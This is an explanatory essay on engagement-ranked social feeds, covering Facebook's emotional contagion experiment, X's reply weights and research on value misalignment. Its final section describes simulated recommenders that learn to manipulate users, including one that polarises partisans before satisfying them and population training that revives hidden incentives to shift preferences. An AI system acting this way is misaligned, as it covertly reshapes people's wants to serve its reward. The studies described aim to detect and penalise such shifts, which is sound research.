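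The survey was about content, so extending it to the order of posts is a guess, though a plausible one. People who wonder whether a feed has changed them may look inward, find only their reasons for their views, and conclude that it hasn't. They can't look inside anyone else, so they may judge its effect on other people by a general belief that social media is powerful. The third-person effect doesn't show which half of the comparison is mistaken. People may overestimate how gullible everyone else is and be roughly right about themselves.

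### A feed that seems self-chosen

A recommender works from what people have done, so its recommendations seem to reflect their interests. If someone watches a video about knee pain and then sees five more, the obvious explanation is that they have a bad knee and wanted to know about it.

The user's explanation, that the five videos appeared because of a click, is hard to correct because it is partly right. The user did click, but the selection also depended on how similar people behaved, how much weight the platform gives to viewing time, and which other videos were available. The user remembers the click but doesn't see these other factors. If the user then follows the channel, its videos will keep arriving even in a chronological feed, because the user has now chosen to receive them.

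This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The closest support comes from choice blindness, in which people defend something because they believe they picked it. Wu cites follow-up work in which people who were given the wrong face later chose it more often, so believing you made a choice can apparently help create the preference. To test the idea on a feed, a researcher could show two groups the same posts, tell one group that the posts were selected based on their own activity and the other that an editor selected them, and ask both how much the selection influenced them. The music experiment in which some listeners believed their behaviour shaped their recommendations came close to this test, but its published account covers how people behaved and not whether they felt influenced.

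### Effects too small for one person to see

An effect can also escape notice because it is tiny. The clearest case is an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 of its users from 11 to 18 January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who read each other's posts without meeting.

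Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. For one group of users, Facebook left some of their friends' positive posts out of the feed. Depending on the user, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the user loaded the feed. For a second group, Facebook left out negative posts in the same way. Each group had a control group for which Facebook left out a similar number of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups wrote something that week.

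| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
| Negative | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. The participants wrote 122 million words, or about 200 each, and six or seven of each person's words were positive. At 200 words a week, a person in the first group would have written one fewer positive word every five weeks. Neither that person nor a close friend reading every post would notice the change.

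Facebook could, because of the number of people. Kramer and colleagues give the size of the effect as 0.02 standard deviations, which implies that the share of positive words typically varied between people by about 5 percentage points. When researchers compare two group averages, chance differences between the people in each group leave some uncertainty in the result. With 155,000 people in each group, that uncertainty is roughly

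5 × √(2 / 155,000) ≈ 0.018 percentage points.

The measured fall is more than five times as large as the uncertainty, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 100 people in each group, the uncertainty would have been about 0.7 points, too large to detect an effect of 0.1. A single user is even less able to detect it, with one feed, one week and no control group.

Kramer and colleagues argue that the effect matters despite being small. They write that even their smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That total is large mainly because Facebook had so many users. The averages don't reveal whether everyone shifted slightly or a few vulnerable people shifted a lot, and whether the effect amounts to harm depends on which happened.

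The experiment is also doubtful evidence about emotion. Counting words is a crude way to measure mood, since "I am not happy" contains a positive word. Kramer and colleagues reply that word counts correlate with self-reports and physical signs of well-being. But people may match the tone of what they have just read without feeling any different. The researchers say that imitation alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words after negative posts were removed. This is unconvincing, because removing negative posts leaves a higher proportion of positive ones to imitate.

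According to the paper's summary, people came to share others' emotions "without their awareness". The researchers did not ask participants what they had felt or noticed, so this lack of awareness is an assumption, though a safe one for an effect of this size.

The experiment became notorious over consent. According to the paper, users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the paper's authors worked or studied, had decided that its rules for research on people did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the American rules on human research, and he defended the decision to publish.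 But he was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. Agreeing to a general policy gave users no way to object to this particular change, because they could not see it.

### Friends, shops and newspapers

A sceptic can accept all of this and point out that people also fail to notice how friends, shops and newspapers influence them. The stockings lay on an ordinary display, and Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which people did not recognise that the presence of bystanders affected whether they helped someone in distress. If almost every influence goes unnoticed, then a feed's influence going unnoticed doesn't show that it is powerful.

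The sceptic is right about that. The effect of position on Reddit was sizeable and the effect on Facebook users' words was tiny, but there is little reason to think users could have told them apart. Research on why people fail to notice influence explains why their own reports can't settle how strong a feed's influence is, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that strength.

Recommendation algorithms differ in some ways from older forms of influence, though mostly by degree. A newspaper's slant is the same for all its readers, so critics can quote it and historians can look it up, but a personalised feed leaves no shared copy to criticise. Friends influence one another all the time, but people generally know who their friends are and roughly what they want. A shopkeeper who puts the expensive stockings on the right arranges the display once for everybody, whereas a ranking system rearranges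 it for each visitor, using records of what worked on that visitor before.

The largest difference is that a platform can measure effects its users cannot detect. Supermarkets run trials too, but few shops or newspapers can randomly divide hundreds of thousands of people into groups, change what each of them sees, and record every word they write in response. Facebook could detect a change of one word in a thousand, which was too small for the people writing to notice. Outsiders know about it only because the researchers published the result.

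## What do engagement-ranked feeds promote?

Engagement-ranked feeds promote posts that people are likely to react to. The weights that platforms have given to different reactions show which ones they reward most. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights.

### Likes against replies

According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's published weights were 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. These weights are no longer in use, but they show how an engagement-ranked feed scores posts.

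Suppose a user could see either of two posts. One has photographs of a footbridge that volunteers have repaired. In the other, the writer sneers at everyone who voted for the user's party.

| | Footbridge photos | Sneering post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 4% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.19 | 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.54 = 0.56 |

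The sneering post scores about three times as high as the photographs, even though the user is ten times as likely to like the photographs. Almost all of the post's score comes from the 4% chance of a reply, and the formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's more recent code, explains that the ranking weights multiply predicted probabilities and partly make up for how often people do each thing. Replies are rare, so with a small weight they would hardly affect the ranking. Giving replies 27 times the weight of likes therefore doesn't mean that Twitter thought a reply was worth 27 likes. But the correction is the same for every post, so a post that is unusually good at provoking replies still gains a lot.

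The 2023 formula also lowered a post's score when the model predicted negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that this prediction carried a high weight. If the model had expected the user to respond that way, the sneering post could have lost its lead.

The number 27 also causes some confusion because it has been used for two different comparisons. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. In the revised list, a reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts.

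### What X has changed since

By JOPR's reading, the code that X released in August 2026 still weighted a like at 0.5 but a reply at only 5. Ignoring reposts, the footbridge photographs would now score 0.125 and the sneering post 0.21, so the sneering post would still score higher, but by a smaller margin.

X also raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 when two users follow each other and one replies to the other's original post. If the photographs came from one of these mutual followers, they would score 0.20. If the sneering post came from a stranger, it would lose a quarter of its score and fall to 0.16, so the photographs would rank above it.

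Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has said that this was the purpose of the change. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company knew angry replies brought people more of the same, and that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts written to make people angry. He described the change as a 15-fold boost for friends' posts and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. JOPR's account of the code implies a smaller boost, since adding 15 to a weight of 5 multiplies it by four. Outsiders would need X's data to check how much ragebait the change removed.

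The weights have kept changing. In late 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user named Mick, listed weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description, predicted replies to such posts don't count towards their ranking. He could not confirm that this rule was in force because one switch is missing from the public code.

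Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October 2026 Musk announced a model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and another that searches for posts people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much influence either model has. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute praised Twitter for apparently leaving such predictions out, because people stop to stare at things they would never choose to share. A post can hold a reader's attention with a long, careful explanation or with an outrageous claim.

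Published weights show what a company rewards, but not what fills the feed. The feed's contents also depend on the trained models, which Twitter withheld in 2023, and on what people post.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, five years before Twitter published its weights, Facebook also moved to promote posts that drew replies. It announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site.

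In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a less flattering account, based on internal documents that former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen had copied. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site. The new scheme gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the two people were.

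Facebook's own researchers later concluded that the change was having unhealthy effects on political posts and news. Publishers and parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares, and reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and abuse. Staff proposed removing the formula's boost for posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but according to one internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if it would materially reduce interactions.

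Facebook, now Meta, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. One of its executives said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with that. Zuckerberg said that deliberately promoting anger would make no business sense, because advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside it.

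These replies are reasonable, but they mostly answer accusations the researchers had not made. A company can promote anger without wanting to, and can make posts angrier without having caused the country's divisions. However, the documents are mostly internal analyses that a critic of the company chose to copy, and they don't include a public experiment that isolates the effect of the 2018 change from everything else happening in politics at the time.

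The "angry" emoji is a clearer example. According to the Washington Post, which also used the documents, Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. It reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on the site did not fall.

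### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed to measure what the ranking promotes. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance and so could not choose their measures after seeing the results.

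The researchers collected each person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed the data, describes the sample as 806 American residents from an online panel, in February 2023. Twitter released its code about a month later, so the ranking was probably close to the published version. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences between users in age, politics or taste can't explain the result.

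The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said the hostile posts made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked for them, so at least for politics, the ranking did not give people what they said they wanted.

By Efstratiou and colleagues' count, 76.7% of the study's participants placed themselves on the left, so the study is a better guide to how the ranking treated Democrats than to how it affected Twitter users in general. How a post makes people feel when a researcher asks about it may also differ from how they feel a month later.

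Milli and colleagues then ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see. They note that people might still prefer divisive or hostile posts after thinking about it, so it was not obvious that this ranking would help. They could find no earlier study that had measured the political effects of such a ranking.

Feeds reordered by users' stated preferences contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side, but they may also have contained more posts that agreed with users' existing views. When asked what they would like to see, people may reject both insulting and thoughtful posts from the other party. A platform that switched to stated preferences could therefore make its feeds calmer but more one-sided, a trade-off that Milli and colleagues say needs more study.

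### Posts that clash with a user's values

More recent work has looked beyond hostility to what people care about in general. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. (Ziv Epstein is not the Epstein of the search-engine experiments.)

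Participants reported their own values using a standard list of 19, including caring for others, tradition, and protecting nature. They also installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a participant followed, and calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed, an effect they call amplification. X's ranking amplified posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability, nature and concern for everyone.

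The researchers tested whether the feed's ranking suited users by comparing each person's own ranking of the 19 values with the order in which the values appeared in the feed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with users' own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
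| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.302 | no difference by party | no difference by party |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What they thought it amplified | not given | 0.031 | 0.162 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking slightly favored posts from those accounts that conflicted with their values. The correlation between users' values and those the ranking promoted was weak, and for Republicans it was close to zero. In a second preregistered study, it was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and again negative for Democrats (−0.199). The evidence that the ranking conflicts with users' values is therefore much stronger for Democrats than for users as a whole.

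The last row of the table concerns whether people notice the mismatch between the ranking and their values. Democrats correctly sensed that the mismatch was larger for them than for Republicans, but both groups underestimated it.

### Why replies may be responsible

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. They recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds, and compared the values in the posts involved with the participants' own values.

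| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Liking | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, yet X's published weights had counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. If a user replies to posts that offend her, the model learns to show her more of them, and she then has more to reply to, a cycle that Epstein and colleagues call a flywheel.

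This explanation fits the weights and Bier's account, but it rests on little data about replies. The analysis used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% were replies, there were about 65, divided between two parties. The researchers say that nobody has yet tested the mechanism directly. That would require changing the weight on replies for a random group of users and seeing whether the clash shrank.

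The researchers also don't know why Democrats fare worse. In the data, posts with high engagement across the platform fit Republicans' values better, so Democrats may have seen more posts they objected to. Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats might also be more likely to reply to posts they disagree with, but he didn't want to speculate.

Users may also want to see some posts that clash with their values. Someone who replies to a cruel remark about refugees because she cares about them may be glad she had the chance. The study did not establish whether participants regretted these encounters. Milli and colleagues asked people about particular posts, so their smaller claim, about political tweets in 2023, is more secure.

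### When more engagement means less welfare

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that even a platform run with the sincere aim of making its users happy can make them worse off, because it can observe only what they do. On this account, the trouble can arise without badly chosen weights or a company that puts profit first.

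In one model, each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. A user acting on impulse views the next item without weighing whether it is worth the time. A user acting on considered preferences continues only if the next item is worth more than whatever else they could be doing. The log records a view the same way in either case.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A user opens a video app that has ten videos worth watching for her today. Each of those gives her 3 units of benefit, and every video she watches takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. If she thought about it, she would stop after the tenth video. But each time a video ends, there is a probability p that she plays the next one on impulse. On average, she will watch p / (1 − p) videos too many.

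If p is 0.5, she watches one extra video, 11 in all, and gains 30 − 11 = 19 units. The platform now tries two changes. The first adds five more good videos, so she watches 16 and her gain rises to 45 − 16 = 29. The second keeps the original ten good videos but makes the app harder to put down, raising p to 0.95. She now watches 19 extra videos, 29 in all, and her gain falls to 30 − 29 = 1.

Both changes raise engagement, but the harmful one raises it much more. A company that tested both and kept the one with higher engagement would choose the version that leaves its users with almost nothing, and the viewing figures would look like a success. Better material and a stronger pull can both raise total engagement, so a higher total doesn't show whether a change helped or harmed users.

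The model proves only that this can happen. Experiments are needed to show how often it does, and *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports the closest one. The researchers built one algorithm to recommend what people actually wanted and another to recommend what they ideally wanted. In their example, a woman is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. Their results suggest that she would be more likely to read the recommended item if it were the sensational piece, and would enjoy it more. But she would feel afterwards that her time had been less well spent, and would be less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

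If that is right, a platform that recommends tempting content harms its own business in the long run. But the participants only said what they would do, and people who say they won't come back often return. A service that recommends what people wish they wanted would also have to compete with services that recommend things they can't resist.

### What engagement gets right

Engagement is still a useful signal, despite its faults. A platform can't ask every user about every post, while data on behaviour is plentiful, recent and specific. If someone has watched forty videos about restoring clocks, their viewing history shows a real interest that a questionnaire would probably never have asked about.

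Some of the best evidence for this defence comes from Epstein and colleagues, who found that people's likes, reposts and choice of accounts to follow, all of which are behaviour, matched their stated values reasonably well. The results are a much stronger argument against treating a reply as approval than against learning from what people do.

Twitter defended ranking in a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The company said that its metrics and surveys both showed more satisfaction when the best tweets came first, and that people had more conversations and came back more often. The post gave no figures, and the last two benefits are themselves forms of engagement. The claim that users were more satisfied is compatible with Milli and colleagues' findings, because a user may be glad that ranking showed them news from a friend that they would have missed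 and still dislike the political posts it also promoted.

What people say they want may also be unreliable. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites preliminary research in which most American users, across political groups, said they wanted more accurate, nuanced, friendly and educational posts, although such posts don't typically go viral. The feed may fail to give people what they value, but they may also have given the answer that sounded good. The experiment on ideal preferences suggests that both can be partly true, since its participants enjoyed the tempting material more.

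It is therefore most defensible to rank by engagement when actions people take deliberately to get more of something count for more, and actions that a provocation can trigger count for less. X's recent changes to replies move in this direction, but its new interest in viewing time does not.

### Teaching people what to post

Ranking also affects what people post. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that research has focused too much on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with evolution. On this view, the system could be doing serious damage even if experiments found that a few months of ranked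 posts barely changed anyone's opinions.

According to leaked Facebook documents, the people who ran one Polish party's social media estimated that their posts went from 50% negative to 80% negative after the 2018 change, and they blamed the algorithm. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties elsewhere in Europe. The parties were describing harm to themselves that they would have preferred to avoid, though they also had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own nastiness.

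Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility in Twitter's ranked feed compared with the chronological one, as did accounts that Elon Musk replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for agitating posts, attention from Musk and verification. Posting more about politics was in itself associated with lost visibility, so the ranking seems to have favoured an agitating style more than political subject matter. These correlations come from one month of data and can't show that anyone changed their style in response.

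People who post for a living try to please the ranking algorithm. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer on disinformation with just under 2,500 Instagram followers says she learned to edit video, made meme carousels, and gave up evenings and weekends to record quick reactions. She also asked AI tools to write opening lines, but found the results almost always inaccurate and inflammatory. She says she refuses to post clickbait or anything she can't support with a source. One video that took her a few hours to make had 788 views more than a week later. Results like that would give someone with fewer scruples a clear incentive to post clickbait or unsupported claims.

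Publishing a feed's ranking weights shows users what it rewards. In November 2026, Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* used X's code to advise readers on how to post. It recommended cultivating mutual followers, because a reply between them can earn 20 points, and writing posts whose links people will copy, which can also earn 20. It warned against answering viral posts within seconds, because X now hides such replies from the For You feed for 30 days. The advice is fairly harmless, and some of it might improve the posts. But X has had to add penalties for instant replies, begging people to copy links and fishing for replies, which suggests that many users had already learned what the formula rewarded.

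Researchers could better assess Clementson's argument by following the same accounts before and after a change in the ranking weights and measuring whether their posts changed. If he is right, studies like Milli and colleagues', which compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, would underestimate the effect of ranking. The posts in a chronological feed come from people who have spent years learning what a ranked feed rewards, so ranking may have caused some of the anger there too. Users who switched to the chronological feed to avoid that effect would only partly escape it.

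## Can a recommender learn to change what people want?

A recommender can win more clicks if it predicts a user's tastes more accurately or if those tastes become easier to satisfy. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system showed them. Simulated recommenders have learned to cause such shifts, but there is much less evidence from real people.

### The next click and the next twenty

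In an invented example, a news app can show a user either varied news or outrage stories. She clicks on varied news with probability 0.6, however often she sees it. She clicks on the first outrage story with probability 0.5, and each one she sees raises her probability of clicking on the next by 0.05, up to 0.9.

| Stories shown | Expected clicks on varied news | Expected clicks on outrage |
|---|---|---|
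| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

Suppose a user has a 0.6 chance of clicking on varied news and a 0.5 chance of clicking on outrage. A system that maximises the next click shows her varied news. It makes the same choice next time, because she still hasn't seen any outrage and her chances of clicking are unchanged. The calculation leaves out how a story affects her later clicks, so the system gets no reward for changing what she wants.

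A system that maximises clicks over twenty stories recommends outrage stories. It gets 0.15 fewer clicks on the first two stories, makes up the loss by the fifth, and finishes 4.2 clicks ahead.

Engineers usually build the second kind of system with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. A number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ, sets how much a click on the next story counts compared with a click on this one. At γ = 0, only the present click counts. If the user keeps reading indefinitely, outrage wins when

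γ + γ² + … + γ⁸ > 2.

The left side comes from the eight increases of 0.05, and the right side comes from the initial shortfall of 0.1, which is twice one increase. The condition holds when γ is above about 0.68, meaning each click counts for a little over two-thirds as much as the one before. The system therefore doesn't need to look far ahead to favor outrage.

The arithmetic would be the same if the second item were cello music instead of outrage. The user would then be acquiring a taste she may be glad of for life, but a recommender rewarded for clicks would gain equally from either change.

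### Loops without a plan

A next-click system isn't rewarded for changing what people want, but it can still do so. If the user had started with a 0.65 chance of clicking on outrage, the system would have shown her outrage from the beginning and raised that chance to 0.9. Recommenders also experiment with items they have little data on. Showing her three outrage stories as experiments would raise her chance of clicking from 0.5 to 0.65, and the next-click system would then switch to outrage and keep showing it.

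Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind studied loops of this kind in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They simulated a user who chose from five items, out of a pool of 100, in each of 5,000 rounds. Each click moved the user's interest in that item by a small amount, which varied between items, and each failure to click moved it by the same amount in the other direction.

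They compared five recommenders. One was given the user's exact current interests and always showed the five items the user currently liked most. Another picked the items whose appeal was changing fastest. Two used standard methods for balancing items that had already done well against untried ones, and the last chose at random. Under every recommender except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. The recommender that was given the user's current interests caused faster drift than the two that had to estimate them, so better prediction made the drift worse. Even random recommendations made interests drift, though slowly.

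The narrowing depends on the assumption that interest reinforces itself. In a simpler version of the model, Jiang and colleagues show that interest settles at a stable level if it tends to fall back after rising. The simulated user could not get bored, as real people do. The remedies that worked best in the simulation were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which stops the system from showing any one thing for ever. A social feed has plenty of new posts, but they may all be on the same topic.

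### Incentives that reappear

Building only systems that optimize for the next click, and adding some randomness, may not be safe. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that short-sightedness is harder to guarantee than it seems. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive, in this case by changing its users.

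A recommender can raise its average click rate without changing anybody's tastes. Suppose that half of an outlet's readers click on 90% of its inflammatory stories and the other half click on 40%, for an average of 65%. If the second half leave in disgust, the average rises to 90%. A team that looked only at the click rate would see a large improvement, even though the remaining readers' tastes have not changed and the total number of clicks has fallen.

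Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. They used a small game to test whether incentives stay hidden. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should always defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did.

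The researchers then trained many such learners side by side. At intervals, they replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varied the learners' settings. Many learners now cooperated, even though each was still trained to maximize only its present reward. A learner that cooperated in one round started the next with an extra point, so the selection process favored learners that cooperated.

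Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best results. In the outrage example, a four-story test would favour varied news, and a twenty-story test would favour outrage. If one version happened to show more outrage, the company would keep it after a long test, even if every version was built to maximise the next click and nobody on the team had thought about changing users. Longer tests are usually good practice because they show whether people tire of a feature, but they also favour versions that change the people in them.

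To see how this might affect recommendations, Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service. By design, seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. Copying the best learners made the service more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. The extra drift appeared only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

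The researchers also tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This nearly always worked in the simple game but not in the news service. They note that the same problem can arise wherever designers train a system on human feedback.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

The harmful strategies so far have been simple, such as showing more outrage or driving moderates away. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender that learned a strategy with several stages.

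A precise test for "user tampering" compares the trained recommender with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the trained recommender is exploiting its power to change people. The test involves no claim about the system's thoughts and doesn't depend on whether the user notices.

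In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. They also assumed that an article from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. They based this assumption on research that found such a backlash among some social media users.

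The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, so the recommender gave them centrist articles. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

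Users would find the second phase very hard to recognise. A left-wing reader who saw a run of right-wing articles would probably think that the feed was balanced, or that it was poorly matched to her interests.

However, Kasirzadeh and Evans built the backlash into their simulation, so the experiment shows only that a learner can find and use such an effect if it exists. They also used a simple form of reinforcement learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, while large-scale versions have no such guarantee.

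Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude alternative that chose sources at random for ten recommendations, then kept recommending whichever source had drawn the most clicks. The alternative earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training led to the tampering strategy every time, although a safer one was available. It is also mildly encouraging, since a platform might be able to give up tampering without losing many clicks. But about a third of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so some of the alternative's success may have come from accidentally polarising users.

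### Predicting a preference shift before it happens

Experimenting on real users to find out whether a recommender changes them would expose them to the harm in question. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to forecast the change before release. (Micah Carroll also led the later paper that separates incentive, intent, covertness and harm.)

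First, a neural network learns how preferences change from past records of what users saw and what they chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method needs an assumption about how they lead to choices:

P(x) ∝ (share of the list made up of x) × e^(β u·x).

Here x is an item and u is the user's preferences, each written as a list of numbers. Their product u·x is the item's value to the user, and β sets how consistently the user picks valuable items. The network estimates u from each user's history, and training adjusts the network until its estimates fit users' actual choices.

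The second step is to simulate the new recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers a list, and the model draws a likely choice. The researchers add that choice to the history and repeat. Doing this for many simulated users gives a forecast of how tastes would change.

Next, someone has to decide which changes in preference are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat large departures from them as a warning, without trying to define a good change. One safe shift is no change at all. The other, which they call the natural preference shift, is the change a user would undergo with a random feed.

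To measure a departure, they estimate how much a user would have valued the items she chose under the new recommender if she had the safe preferences. In the outrage example, the user ends up with a 0.9 chance of clicking on outrage, whereas with her earlier preferences she would have had a 0.5 chance, and that gap would count against the system.

Finally, the researchers train a new recommender on the sum of three scores, which rate each item a user chooses by the user's current preferences, starting preferences and random-feed preferences. A recommender that satisfies only the tastes it has created can no longer score well.

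They tested the method on simulated users whose choices became more predictable if their preferences moved to certain regions. The table gives total scores.

| Value of chosen items under | Next-choice system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
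| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Users of the long-term system were the most engaged, but judged by their original tastes, what they chose would have had no value to them. The next-choice system pushed tastes in the same direction, though less far. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

The penalised system's high total is not surprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total. The fall in engagement is more informative. It was about 30%, which put engagement below the level of the next-choice system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would be significant for a company that depends on advertising.

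The scores in the table come from systems trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train and test on the learned model, so the researchers tried that as well. The penalised system still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, because it badly underestimated how much that system had changed the simulated users' preferences.

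Carroll and colleagues admit that they designed the simulation so that a long-term system would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and real platforms may not all work this way. They also expect real users to change in more complicated ways, for example because a feed has altered their beliefs about the world.

### What is known about real platforms

Platforms have used reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook papers on it from 2018 and 2020, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues cited work led by YouTube and Meta that had significantly improved performance. This evidence doesn't show that any deployed system had learned to shift users' tastes. A system that plans over one evening's session also has much less opportunity to change someone than one that plans over a year. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so it is closer to a system that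 optimizes for the next click, though the company can still choose the weights based on their long-run results.

Long experiments on real users have appeared more recently, but they mostly measure behaviour. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days, some received a frozen version of the recommender while others received every improvement Netflix made. The improvements increased viewing and made people rely more on recommendations, mainly by replacing the most popular titles with moderately popular ones. Viewing would rise whether the newer system found programmes that suited people better or people's tastes moved towards what it offered.

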